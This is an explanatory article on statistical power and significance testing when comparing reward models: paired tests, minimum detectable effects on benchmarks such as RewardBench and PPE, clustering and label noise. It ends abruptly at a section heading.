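# Statistical power in comparisons of reward models

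## How reward models are compared and what statistical power means

A reward model scores a response to a prompt with a number meant to reflect how good, or how preferred, the response is. Language model developers use these scores when they need far more judgements than people could supply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model under training, known as the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy's weights. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a further use in data preparation, where developers rank sampled responses by reward and train on the best. Other kinds of reward exist, such as judge models that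 check a response against written criteria. *Open Rubric System* (2026) proposes one of these, but calls the single-number reward model the standard in RLHF.

Research groups train many candidate reward models and mostly choose between them by accuracy on a fixed set of labelled examples. The deciding gap can be one percentage point or less. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. It determines how small a gap the comparison has a realistic chance of detecting.

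### Training on preference pairs

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled better (chosen) and the other worse (rejected), by people or by another language model. To build a reward model, a developer usually takes an existing language model and replaces the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) with a small linear layer that outputs one number. The standard method uses only the output at the last token of the response (*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, 2026).

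The usual training loss goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking things from paired comparisons. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from the assumption that each item has a hidden positive strength $p$, and that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ turns it into a score $r$ that can take any value, and the probability then depends only on the difference of the two scores:

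$$P(\text{chosen preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c}+e^{r_r}} = \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the rewards of the chosen and the rejected response. In other words, the difference of two rewards is the log-odds that one response is preferred. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the Bradley–Terry loss:

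$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

Suppose the model gives the chosen response a score of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model's probability for the label is $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$ and the loss is $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Adding 100 to both scores does not change the probability or the loss, so a reward is meaningful only relative to another reward for the same prompt.

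The test score is cruder than the loss. Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs on which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, built the benchmark RewardBench on this rule: the chosen response either outscores the rejected one, which counts as a win, or it does not. A margin of 0.01 and a margin of 5 earn the same single win, though the losses are about 0.69 and 0.007. A pair with a margin near zero can therefore flip from right to wrong on a very small change in the weights. (RewardBench 2, the harder successor, mostly sets one chosen response against three rejected ones, so guessing scores 25% rather than 50%. An item is still either right or wrong.)

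### The usual comparison

In the standard experiment, researchers train two variants, A and B, once each, score both on the same test set, and keep the one that scores higher. They choose most of a reward model's design this way: the loss, the base model, the number of parameters, the training data, and the number of epochs (passes through the data).

The comparisons in *EditReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for instruction-guided image editing, are typical. The paper tests a loss that regresses on individual ratings against a loss on pairs, a shared output head against several heads, and three ways of combining the heads' scores. It adopts the version with the best benchmark results, 63.97 on one test set and 59.50 on another. It also compares base models. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) compares model sizes and reports pairwise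 accuracies of 89.1%, 95.8% and 97.3% at 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. It then uses the 7-billion model, which was nearly as accurate as the largest and reduced the compute needed for the later reinforcement learning.

Malik and colleagues worked on a larger scale, training 120 reward models with different base models, data mixtures, learning rates and numbers of epochs. Researchers had usually stopped after one epoch for fear of overfitting, but Malik and colleagues concluded that more than one can help, noting that eight of their eighteen best models had two. Some of the gaps they found were small. When they started reward models from three successive training stages of one 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, the best results with the combined data were 68.2, 68.7 and 68.7. In the spatial study, by contrast, going from 3 to 7 billion parameters added 6.7 points. Results tables usually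 include nothing to show whether a gap of half a point or 6.7 points would reappear if the experiment were repeated.

### Checkpoints and recipes

Each row of such a table gives the score of one checkpoint, meaning one trained model. Most readers want to know about the recipe, the procedure that produced the checkpoint and would produce a slightly different one if run again.

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, illustrated the distinction between a trained classifier and the algorithm that produces it with two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells ships one trained classifier and needs to know whether that classifier is its best. A company that sells an e-mail program that learns each user's junk mail ships a learning algorithm, which will train again on every customer's machine.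 Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, made the same distinction for pretrained language models, between the "artifact" an experiment tested and the "procedure" behind it. They released 25 separately trained copies of BERT so that other researchers could study the procedure.

Reward models can reasonably be compared as checkpoints or as training recipes. Someone choosing a finished reward model for best-of-N sampling needs to know which checkpoint is better, and a test set with enough items can answer that. Someone choosing a loss for a future training run needs to know which recipe is better, which also requires training with each recipe several times, using different seeds (the numbers that fix the random parts of training). No number of test items can replace these repeated runs. A million preference pairs would show almost certainly which of two checkpoints is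 better on pairs of that kind, but not whether the winner came from a better recipe or a lucky run.

Papers often compare single checkpoints and then draw conclusions about training recipes. Malik and colleagues advise readers to take the recipe of a high-scoring model rather than the checkpoint, which is sensible, since they found that a reward model works best on a policy of the same lineage. But their table of base models and data mixtures lists only the top checkpoint for each combination. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found that they had done the same thing while fine-tuning language models to reason in Greek. All their claims had the form "recipe A scored x, recipe B scored y, therefore B is worse", which assumes that running recipe A twice would give x both times. They had built five more training corpora before they checked this assumption.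 They compare the check to measuring the same object twice to learn how precise a ruler is.

Some recent papers distinguish between results for particular trained checkpoints and results for training recipes. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) states that its confidence intervals hold only for the trained checkpoints, and reports variation between seeds separately. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) goes further by testing recipes for reward models. It compares the Bradley–Terry loss with four alternatives, using three training runs, and computes intervals by resampling both the prompts and the runs. However, three runs give limited information about the spread between runs, and resampling them does not add any.

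### Power and the error types, on 100 pairs

Take two reward models and 100 preference pairs. Model A is right on 74 of them and model B on 71. Test sets this small are common inside larger benchmarks: many of the subsets that make up RewardBench hold 100 pairs or fewer. The totals alone do not say how the right answers overlap, so assume this breakdown:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 64 | 10 |
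| A wrong | 7 | 19 |

Only the 17 pairs where exactly one model is right help show which is better; the 64 that both get right and the 19 that both get wrong do not. The share of pairs where exactly one model is right, here 17%, is the discordance rate. If A and B were equally good, each of these 17 pairs would be like a fair coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 7 would occur about 63% of the time. The lead of three is therefore almost no evidence that either model is better. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, the standard paired test for two classifiers, which compares them item by item so that shared difficulty cancels out. At the usual 5% significance level, a significant result requires a split of at least 13 to 4, a gap of nine percentage points.

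A false positive, or Type I error, is concluding that two equally good models differ. Testing at the 5% level limits this to one in twenty comparisons of equally good models. A false negative, or Type II error, is failing to detect a real difference, and power is one minus the probability of that failure. Computing power requires assuming a true difference. If A is really three points better, so that each of the 17 discordant pairs favors A with probability 10/17, the test is significant in about 11% of samples. An experiment of this size would therefore miss a real three-point advantage nearly nine times in ten, so its failure to find one is hardly evidence that the models are equal.

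The three-point difference used here is an assumption about the true difference, and it happens to match the observed gap. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warn against putting an observed gap into the formula and treating the result as the experiment's power. They recommend computing power before the evaluation, for a range of plausible differences.

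Researchers conventionally ask for 80% power. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a comparison would detect with 80% power at the 5% level. With 17 discordant pairs in 100 it is about 11 points, corresponding to a true split of roughly 14 to 3. (How it shrinks as the test set grows is the subject of the next section.)

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. If the true difference is three points, a result is significant only when the sample shows a gap of nine or more in either direction. Over many repeats, the significant gaps would average about ten points, more than three times the true difference, and about 3% of them would favour the worse model. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls the exaggeration a Type M error, for magnitude, and a significant result in the wrong direction a Type S error, for sign. The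 expected exaggeration is a harmless factor of 1.12 at 80% power, but it becomes a problem once power falls below about 50%.

Card and colleagues give a similar example with people instead of pairs, in which 65% of a population prefers system B to system A. A sample of 100 people has more than 80% power to detect this preference, and a sample of 25 has about 30%. In the smaller sample, a preference for B is significant only if at least 18 of the 25 people (72%) share it, so any significant result for B overstates the true 65%.

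*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a reply to Gelman and Carlin, argues that these measures help neither to design a study nor to interpret its results, and recommends testing against a minimum effect of interest instead. That is a reasonable proposal for reward models, since a group could decide in advance that a gain of less than one point does not justify changing the loss function. The objection is to the measures' usefulness and does not affect the arithmetic above. If only large gaps can pass a test, the gaps reported as significant will still be large.

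Keeping the higher-scoring model is still reasonable. With a true advantage of three points and the same 17 discordant pairs, the better model scores higher about 77% of the time, so if A and B cost the same and one of them has to be used, A is the right pick. But the pick should not be treated as a finding, because the rule has no threshold. Unless the scores tie exactly, it produces a winner even when the two variants are equally good. A group could then choose a more expensive variant, or other groups could copy the choice, because of a chance difference.

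### Where the noise comes from

The example accounted for one source of noise, the sampling of test items. Another 100 pairs from the same source would have given different totals. Using more pairs reduces this noise, which is the only kind that an ordinary confidence interval on a benchmark score covers.

When a pair is mislabeled, so that the "chosen" response is really the worse one, the reward model that misjudged the pair gets credit instead of the one that judged it correctly. Collecting more pairs of the same quality does not reduce the share of wrong labels.

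Training also adds randomness. The seed sets the initial weights of the reward head and the order in which the model sees the data, so two runs of the same recipe produce different checkpoints with different scores. Dietterich wrote that a sound test must allow for this randomness and for the choice of training data, among other things, and concluded that the only way to account for either is to run the learning algorithm several times. McNemar's test on a single pair of checkpoints cannot measure either, and he advised using it to compare algorithms only where there is reason to think both are small. It also helps to separate these two sources from variation in the scoring. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), on training language models to act as agents, does this by evaluating one checkpoint twice and also rerunning the whole training pipeline.

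A group that trains twenty variants of a reward model and reports the best one has selected partly for quality and partly for luck, because the top score is more likely than the others to have been raised by noise. A larger test set or a training recipe that varies less between runs reduces the effect of luck, but the reliable remedy is to score the selected model again on pairs that were not used to choose it.

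## What the size of a test set can resolve

If two trained reward models score the same preference pairs, every label is correct, and neither model is retrained, chance enters only through the choice of pairs for the test set. The smallest difference that a test set of a given size can detect under these conditions is a best case. Wrong labels and retraining are covered later.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of items that the test's builders could equally well have used. The aim is then to determine which model is better on that population. This is usually what matters, because a reward model is used to score responses outside the test set. Comparing models only on the exact pairs in the test set requires no statistics, just a count of how many pairs each model ranks correctly.

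### The standard error of one accuracy

Record 1 for each item the model gets right and 0 for each it gets wrong. If the model is right on a share $p$ of the population, a single result has variance $p(1-p)$, and the average of $n$ independent results has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The standard error is the square root of that:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 75% accuracy, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points for 100 pairs, 1.4 for 1,000 and 0.43 for 10,000. Halving it takes four times as many pairs. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so a model that scores 75% on 1,000 pairs has an interval from about 72% to 78%.

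### The standard error of a difference

Comparing two models on the same pairs requires a different calculation. Suppose A and B have both scored 2,000 pairs, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 1,380 | 170 |
| A wrong | 130 | 320 |

A is right on 1,550 pairs (77.5%) and B on 1,510 (75.5%), so A leads by two points. Give each pair a score of +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if the models agree. The average of these scores is the gap in accuracy, $\Delta$. Squaring them turns every discordant pair into a 1 and leaves every other pair at 0, so the average square is the discordance rate, $d$. The variance of one score is the average square minus the square of the average, which gives

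$$\text{SE}(\text{difference}) = \sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) derives the same variance. In the example, 300 of the 2,000 pairs are discordant, so $d$ is 15% and the standard error is 0.86 of a point. Leaving out $\Delta^2$ changes that by about a thousandth of a point. The formula doesn't include the models' individual accuracies, so two models that both score around 60% can be compared as precisely as two that score around 90%, provided $d$ is the same.

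### Why overlapping intervals are the wrong test

The difference between two models can be significant even when their separate error bars overlap, so checking for overlap, as readers often do, can miss it. In the example, A's 95% interval runs from 75.7% to 79.3% and B's from 73.6% to 77.4%, an overlap of 1.7 points. Yet the gap between the models is 2.3 paired standard errors from zero, which is significant at the 5% level.

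The overlap check is wrong in two ways. It adds the two margins of error together, although independent errors partly cancel and combine as the square root of the sum of squares. It also treats the errors as independent, although both models were tested on the same pairs. If the test set happens to contain many hard pairs, both scores fall and the gap barely changes. Miller writes the paired variance as the sum of the two models' variances minus twice the covariance of their scores. Here, the correlation between A's and B's right and wrong answers is 0.58, enough to remove more than half of the variance. For these 2,000 pairs, the intervals stop overlapping only at a gap of 3.7 points. A test that combines the errors correctly but ignores the pairing requires a gap of 2.6 points, and the paired test requires 1.7.

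A table with a separate error bar for each model can make real differences look like noise. A paired test requires the result on every item, not just the totals. Lambert and colleagues released the scores behind RewardBench for further analysis, so anyone can run paired tests on the models they evaluated.

### McNemar's test and the paired bootstrap, step by step

McNemar's test uses only the 300 discordant pairs. If the models were equally good, each would win about 150 of them. A won 170. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

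$$\chi^2 = \frac{(170-130)^2}{170+130} = \frac{1600}{300} \approx 5.33$$

If the two models were equally good, a value this large would occur about 2.1% of the time. The exact version of the test, applied earlier to 100 pairs, gives 2.4%. The lead is therefore significant at the 5% level, though not by much.

The paired bootstrap reaches the same result by brute force:

1. Draw 2,000 pairs at random from the 2,000, with replacement, so that some pairs appear twice or more and others not at all. Keep A's and B's results on each pair together.
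2. Compute the gap in accuracy on this new set. One draw might contain 161 pairs that only A got right and 138 that only B got right, a gap of 1.15 points.
3. Repeat 10,000 times and sort the gaps.
4. Take the middle 95% as the confidence interval.

Here the interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points, and B ties or leads in about 1% of the resamples. Doubling that figure for a two-sided test gives 2%, the same as McNemar's test. Wang shows that, in general, the bootstrap, the sign test (which is the exact McNemar's test when each result is either right or wrong) and the variance formula give nearly the same answer. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many items. It is useful when the score is more complicated, as several reward model scores are.

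To compare more than two models, one can use a repeated-measures analysis of variance, a standard way to compare several treatments on the same subjects. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that the paired standard error is the two-model case of this method.

### Where the normal curve fails

The 1.96 in these intervals comes from the normal curve. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies using this curve for averages, but it describes them well only when there are enough items. To measure how many are enough, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew 100 true accuracies at random and simulated 200 test sets for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100. They then counted how often the interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. The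 plain bootstrap also fell short of 95%, and both methods did badly on small paired comparisons.

The standard error formula fails most clearly when a model gets everything right. Some subsets of RewardBench are easy enough for small reward models to reach 100%, and one of them, MT Bench Easy, has only 28 pairs. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, even though 28 right answers don't prove that the model never errs. For the same score, the Wilson interval, a 1927 method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for single accuracies, runs from 88% to 100%. They also recommend a Bayesian interval that assumes every accuracy is equally likely before the test, and it gives almost the same range.

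Wang considers the normal curve adequate above about 100 items, while Bowyer and colleagues ask for a few hundred and decline to name a firm threshold. For two reward models on the same pairs, the number of discordant pairs is a better guide than the number of items. With five discordant pairs, even a 5–0 split has a p-value of 6%, so no result can be significant at the 5% level. At a discordance rate of 15%, a 28-pair subset would usually contain about four discordant pairs. The Precise Instruction Following domain of RewardBench 2, with 160 items, would contain about 24. Significance under the exact test would then require a split of at least 18 to 6, a gap of 7.5 points, compared with 6.0 points under the normal formula.

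These errors are small compared with the others in this section. An interval with 92.5% coverage instead of 95% misses the true value 7.5% of the time rather than 5%, whereas the overlap check more than doubled the gap needed for significance, from 1.7 points to 3.7. On small subsets the exact test takes no extra effort, so there is little reason to use anything else.

### Estimating power by simulation

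All this concerns a result already in hand. To estimate power before an evaluation, Card and colleagues recommend simulation, which takes minutes on a laptop. For two models scored right or wrong, the procedure is:

1. Choose a number of items, a true gap in accuracy, and a rate at which the models agree.
2. Convert these into probabilities. A gap of 2 points and agreement of 90% mean that only the better model is right on 6% of items and only the worse one on 4%.
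3. Draw a random test set with those probabilities and run McNemar's test on it.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The share of runs that are significant in the right direction is the power.

The simulation needs no assumption about how accurate the models are, because McNemar's test ignores the items on which they agree. With 500 items, Card and colleagues found that the example in step 2 has a power of about 25%. In the runs that reached significance, the estimated gap was on average 1.9 times the true gap, so a real difference of 2 points would typically appear as almost 4. With 2,000 items, power rose to nearly 80% and the exaggeration fell to a factor of 1.1. Power was also adequate with 500 items when they assumed either a gap of 4 points or agreement on 97.5% of items.

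The normal approximation would have given 29% for the 500-item case instead of 25%. They differ because an exact test can reject only at whole numbers of pairs, which makes it slightly more conservative. More importantly, simulation also works for scores with no convenient formula. A group can simulate prompts with several pairs each, or a weighted average of domains, and apply the test it plans to use.

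### The minimum detectable effect

For plain accuracy a formula is quicker. The test is significant when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Observed gaps scatter around the true one, and 80% of them land above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. So the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors for 80% of samples to clear the bar:

$$\text{MDE} \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad n \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{\text{MDE}^2}$$

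If $d$ is 15%, detecting a difference of one percentage point takes 7.85 × 0.15 / 0.01² ≈ 11,800 pairs. Detecting a two-point difference takes about 2,900 pairs, and a half-point difference about 47,000.

Miller's version of the formula has extra terms for randomness in the model's answers, which evaluators can reduce by asking each question several times. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang finds that this kind of noise usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging can help a great deal. But a standard reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so scoring it repeatedly adds no information. Exceptions include judge models that write out their reasoning and the design in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026),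 which draws many random rewards for one response and averages them. For all other reward models, improving precision requires more items or a more efficient analysis.

The formula also requires a value for $d$, which papers on reward models seldom report. Two results on other kinds of model suggest a range. Across many evaluations of language models, Wang found that the variance of a paired difference is close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy of either model. Two models with unrelated errors would disagree on a share $2p(1-p)$ of items, so the rule implies that real models disagree about half as often. It gives a $d$ of 19% at 75% accuracy and 9% at 90%. Card and colleagues fitted a regression to the predictions of ten language models from the BERT era, around 2018 to 2020. At the same accuracies, their equation gives 16% and 7% for models whose accuracies differ by one point. The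 two estimates are close even though they come from very different models.

A discordance rate of 15% is therefore a fair guess for two reward models with accuracies near 80%. It is probably too high for two variants with the same base model and data, which should make many of the same mistakes, and too low for benchmarks on which models score 50 or 60%. Card and colleagues compared 144 systems submitted to a question-answering benchmark and found a correlation of 0.99 between agreement rates on validation data and those on test data. A group can therefore estimate the rate for its own two reward models by counting their disagreements on a validation set, then work out how large a test set it needs.

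### What common test sets can detect

The benchmarks used in reward model papers range from a few hundred items to more than 16,000. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in its four main sections, and RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts. JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, has two sets, of 350 and 270 pairs. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), is much larger. It includes 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models.

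Other groups test on pairs held out from the training data. Lambert and colleagues used a version of Anthropic's helpfulness data with 6,192 test pairs. They note that UltraFeedback, a popular training set, came without a test set, so its users have to set pairs aside themselves. HelpSteer2, a smaller set of rated responses, has a validation split that yields roughly 500 pairs. The table includes rows for splits of 500 and 2,000 pairs.

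The entries are minimum detectable effects in percentage points, calculated as $2.8\sqrt{d/n}$ on the assumption that all items are independent and count equally.

| Test set | Items | $d$ = 5% | $d$ = 15% | $d$ = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 5.0 | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| JudgeBench, smaller set | 270 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 8.5 |
| JudgeBench, larger set | 350 | 3.3 | 5.8 | 7.5 |
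| Held-out split of 500 | 500 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Held-out split of 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Anthropic helpfulness test data | 6,192 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| PPE human votes | 16,038 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

At a discordance rate of 15%, only the PPE votes can reliably reveal a difference of one point. Even for that set, the true minimum detectable effect is larger than the table shows. Frick and colleagues exclude tie votes when they compute accuracy, so fewer than 16,038 items count. Accuracy is also low, around 60%, which suggests a $d$ near 25%. With that $d$, and if a quarter of the votes were ties, the minimum detectable effect would be about 1.3 points.

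The top left entry is also too optimistic. With 160 items and a $d$ of 5%, about eight pairs would be discordant, and the exact test would require all eight to favour the same model.

An observed gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which is 70% of the entry in the table. On RewardBench at 15%, that threshold is about 1.4 points. If the true gap were 1.4 points, the observed gap would reach the threshold only about half the time.

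Published comparisons fall on both sides of these limits. Wang and colleagues list results for two older reward models, internlm2-7b-reward and Eurus-RM-7b, alongside those for their diffusion reward model. The two older models score 59.4 and 58.4 on JudgeBench. That one-point gap is far too small to show which model is better, even if the score pools all 620 pairs and the models disagree on only 5% of them. On RewardBench 2 they score 53.4 and 58.1, which reverses their order, and the gap of 4.7 points is large enough to take seriously.

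### The cost of an unweighted average

The table counts every item equally, but RewardBench 2 does not. Malik and colleagues score each of six domains separately and then take a plain average of the six scores:

| Domain | Items | What the reward model has to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | the response without factual errors |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | the response that obeys an exact constraint, such as avoiding a letter |
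| Math | 183 | the correct solution |
| Safety | 450 | the right choice between complying and refusing |
| Focus | 495 | the response that answers the question asked |
| Ties | 102 | any of several equally correct answers |

There is a good reason for the plain average: without it, Focus would count almost five times as much as Ties merely because it was easier to collect. But the average inherits the noise of its smallest parts. Each domain has a weight of one sixth, so the variance of the average is 1/36 of the sum of the six domain variances. If a single item has the same variance everywhere, the benchmark is as precise as a simple test of

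$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{36}{\frac{1}{475}+\frac{1}{160}+\frac{1}{183}+\frac{1}{450}+\frac{1}{495}+\frac{1}{102}} \approx 1{,}290$$

items. The averaging throws away the equivalent of almost 600 prompts, and the minimum detectable effect at a $d$ of 15% rises from 2.5 points to 3.0. Ties, Math and Precise Instruction Following hold 24% of the items and produce 77% of the variance.

Equal variances are a simplification, because some domains are much harder for models than others. An 8-billion-parameter reward model that Malik and colleagues trained scored 44.4% on Precise Instruction Following and 90.7% on Focus. Wang's rule assigns more discordant items to harder domains. Applied to this model's six scores, it gives a minimum detectable effect of 3.4 points for the plain average of the domain scores and 2.5 points for a score that counts every item equally. The small domains tend to be the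 hard ones, so averaging by domain loses more power than it would if the variances were equal.

On the leaderboard in the 2025 paper, the models in eighth to fifteenth place have averages between 76.7 and 75.3. Even the largest gap between them, 1.4 points, would be significant only if $d$ were below about 7%, which is unlikely for models with different architectures and training data, so their order is mostly uninformative. The leader, at 84.1, is well ahead of all eight.

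RewardBench loses less precision to weighting because its sections are larger and closer in size. Lambert and colleagues weight mathematics and code equally within the reasoning section, despite their different sizes, and then average the sections. Without the older test sets, which enter at half weight, the 2,985 pairs give about as much precision as 2,240 equally weighted pairs. If exactly one of the two models is right on 15% of pairs, the minimum detectable effect rises from 2.0 to 2.3 points.

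The Ties score needs separate treatment because it combines two measurements rather than being a plain accuracy. Its prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several right answers. The first measurement is whether every right answer outscores every wrong one. The second is whether the margin between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones, so a model loses credit for strongly preferring "red" to "green". McNemar's test does not apply to this combined score, but the bootstrap does. The analyst resamples prompts within each domain, recomputes all six scores for both models, averages each model's scores, and records the gap between the two averages.

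Resampling within domains matters because every version of the benchmark would have the same six domains in the same proportions. Qiu (2026) shows this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* with MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems sorted by subject and difficulty. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 99% of the time when the mix of subjects and levels was held fixed across draws, but only 58% of the time when the mix varied.

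### Several pairs from one prompt

All the formulas so far assume that items are drawn independently. Many reward model test sets violate this assumption because they include several pairs from the same prompt. A model that interprets the prompt incorrectly is likely to get all of those pairs wrong, so the fifth pair adds much less information than the first.

Besides human votes, PPE contains questions with checkable answers, from sources such as mathematics and coding benchmarks. For each question, Frick and colleagues collected 32 responses from one language model, then drew five pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect response. A full benchmark of 512 questions gives 2,560 pairs. At a $d$ of 25%, the minimum detectable effect would be 2.8 points if all the pairs were independent, and 6.2 points if the five results for a question always agreed, because there would then be only 512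 independent results. The actual figure is somewhere between the two.

Survey statisticians express this as a design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of pairs per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on pairs from the same prompt. Suppose the 2,000 pairs on which A led B by two points came from 400 prompts with five pairs each. If the differences between the models had a correlation of 0.2 within a prompt, the design effect would be 1.8 and the standard error would grow from 0.86 to 1.16 points. The p-value would rise from 2% to about 8%, so the lead would no longer be significant.

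Measured design effects range from small to very large. Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models. On RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage, the correct standard error was 1.1 times the naive one. On DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, it was three times the naive one. Qiu used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates variants of school mathematics problems by changing details in templates. A score based on 100 problems, one from each of 100 templates, had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 10 variants of each of 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

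RewardBench probably has the same problem in its code section. The section has six subsets of 164 pairs, one per programming language, and the underlying collection translates the same 164 problems into each language. Miller reports figures for a similar case, MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions in ten languages. Its correct standard error was 1.88 times the naive one, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of a question. With that correlation, the 984 code pairs would give about as much information as 410 independent pairs. This is a rough guide at best, because Miller's figure is for one model's score. A comparison depends on the correlation between the differences in the models' scores, and part of what the versions of a problem share cancels out in those differences.

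The remedy is to resample prompts instead of pairs. In this clustered bootstrap, the analyst draws prompts with replacement, takes all the pairs belonging to each prompt drawn, and computes the gap as before. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the equivalent for several paraphrases of one question and calls this the standard remedy. Miller gives a formula that accounts for clustering without resampling, and *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that handles both pairing and clustering. These methods are not new to statistics, but evaluation practice lags behind them. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites an estimate by Solomon Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

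In PPE, the cluster should be the question, not the batch of 32 responses, because four language models each answered their own random selection of questions and one question can appear under several of them. Qiu made the mistake of using too small a unit in a first analysis, which separated the templates used for planning from those used for checking, although many templates on the two sides came from the same original question.

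The clustered bootstrap is also unreliable when there are few clusters. In Qiu's experiments, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. In a separate test on software tasks from a single code repository, the intervals never contained the true value, because with only one source there is nothing to resample. Qiu estimates the correlation from earlier results on a wider range of sources and widens the ordinary interval accordingly, which brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated mathematics sets.

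Most reward model benchmarks have hundreds of prompts, so the number of prompts is seldom a problem, but the number of models that wrote the responses can be. The 290 pairs that RewardBench takes from AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, come from three match-ups between language models. In one of them, GPT-4 Turbo wrote all 100 chosen responses and the much weaker Alpaca 7B wrote all 100 rejected ones. A reward model that simply gave higher scores to GPT-4 Turbo's style would do well on all 100 pairs. Resampling the prompts can show how its score would vary with other questions put to the same two models, but not how it would do on responses from other models. RewardBench 2 and the PPE votes are less exposed to this problem because each covers responses from 20 models.

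## What wrong labels and unstable scoring do to a comparison

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct and every score is fixed. In practice, annotators contradict each other and themselves, automatic checks pass bad responses, and a reward model's scores can change with the settings of the software that runs it. A larger test set compensates for some of these problems but makes others worse.

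### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose a share $e$ of the pairs have their labels the wrong way round, and that these errors have nothing to do with either model. A swapped label reverses the result for both models at once. If only A was right on a pair, now only B is, so the pair is still discordant and the discordance rate $d$ stays the same. But the true gap $\Delta$ now counts in A's favour only on a share $1-e$ of the pairs and against it on a share $e$:

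$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = (1-e)\Delta - e\Delta = (1-2e)\Delta$$

Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give the same factor for the error rate of a two-class classifier. As long as $e$ is below one half, the better model still has the higher expected score, so a large enough test set will find it. (For items with four responses, as in RewardBench 2, their formula gives a milder factor of $1-4e/3$, provided a wrong label is equally likely to fall on any of the other three.)

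If a fraction $e$ of the labels are wrong, the measured gap between two models shrinks to $1-2e$ times its true size. The number of items needed for 80% power is proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so it grows by a factor of $1/(1-2e)^2$. That factor is 1.6 at 10% error, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

In the earlier example of 2,000 pairs, only A was right on 170 and only B on 130. If 20% of the labels were wrong, A would on average keep 136 of its 170 wins and gain 26 of B's, for a total of 162, while B would have 138. The gap would fall from 2 points to 1.2, and the p-value would rise from 2% to about 17%. If the true gap is 2 points, the wrong labels reduce power from 64% to 28%. Reaching 80% power then takes about 8,200 pairs, compared with 2,900 when all labels are correct.

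### Errors that take sides

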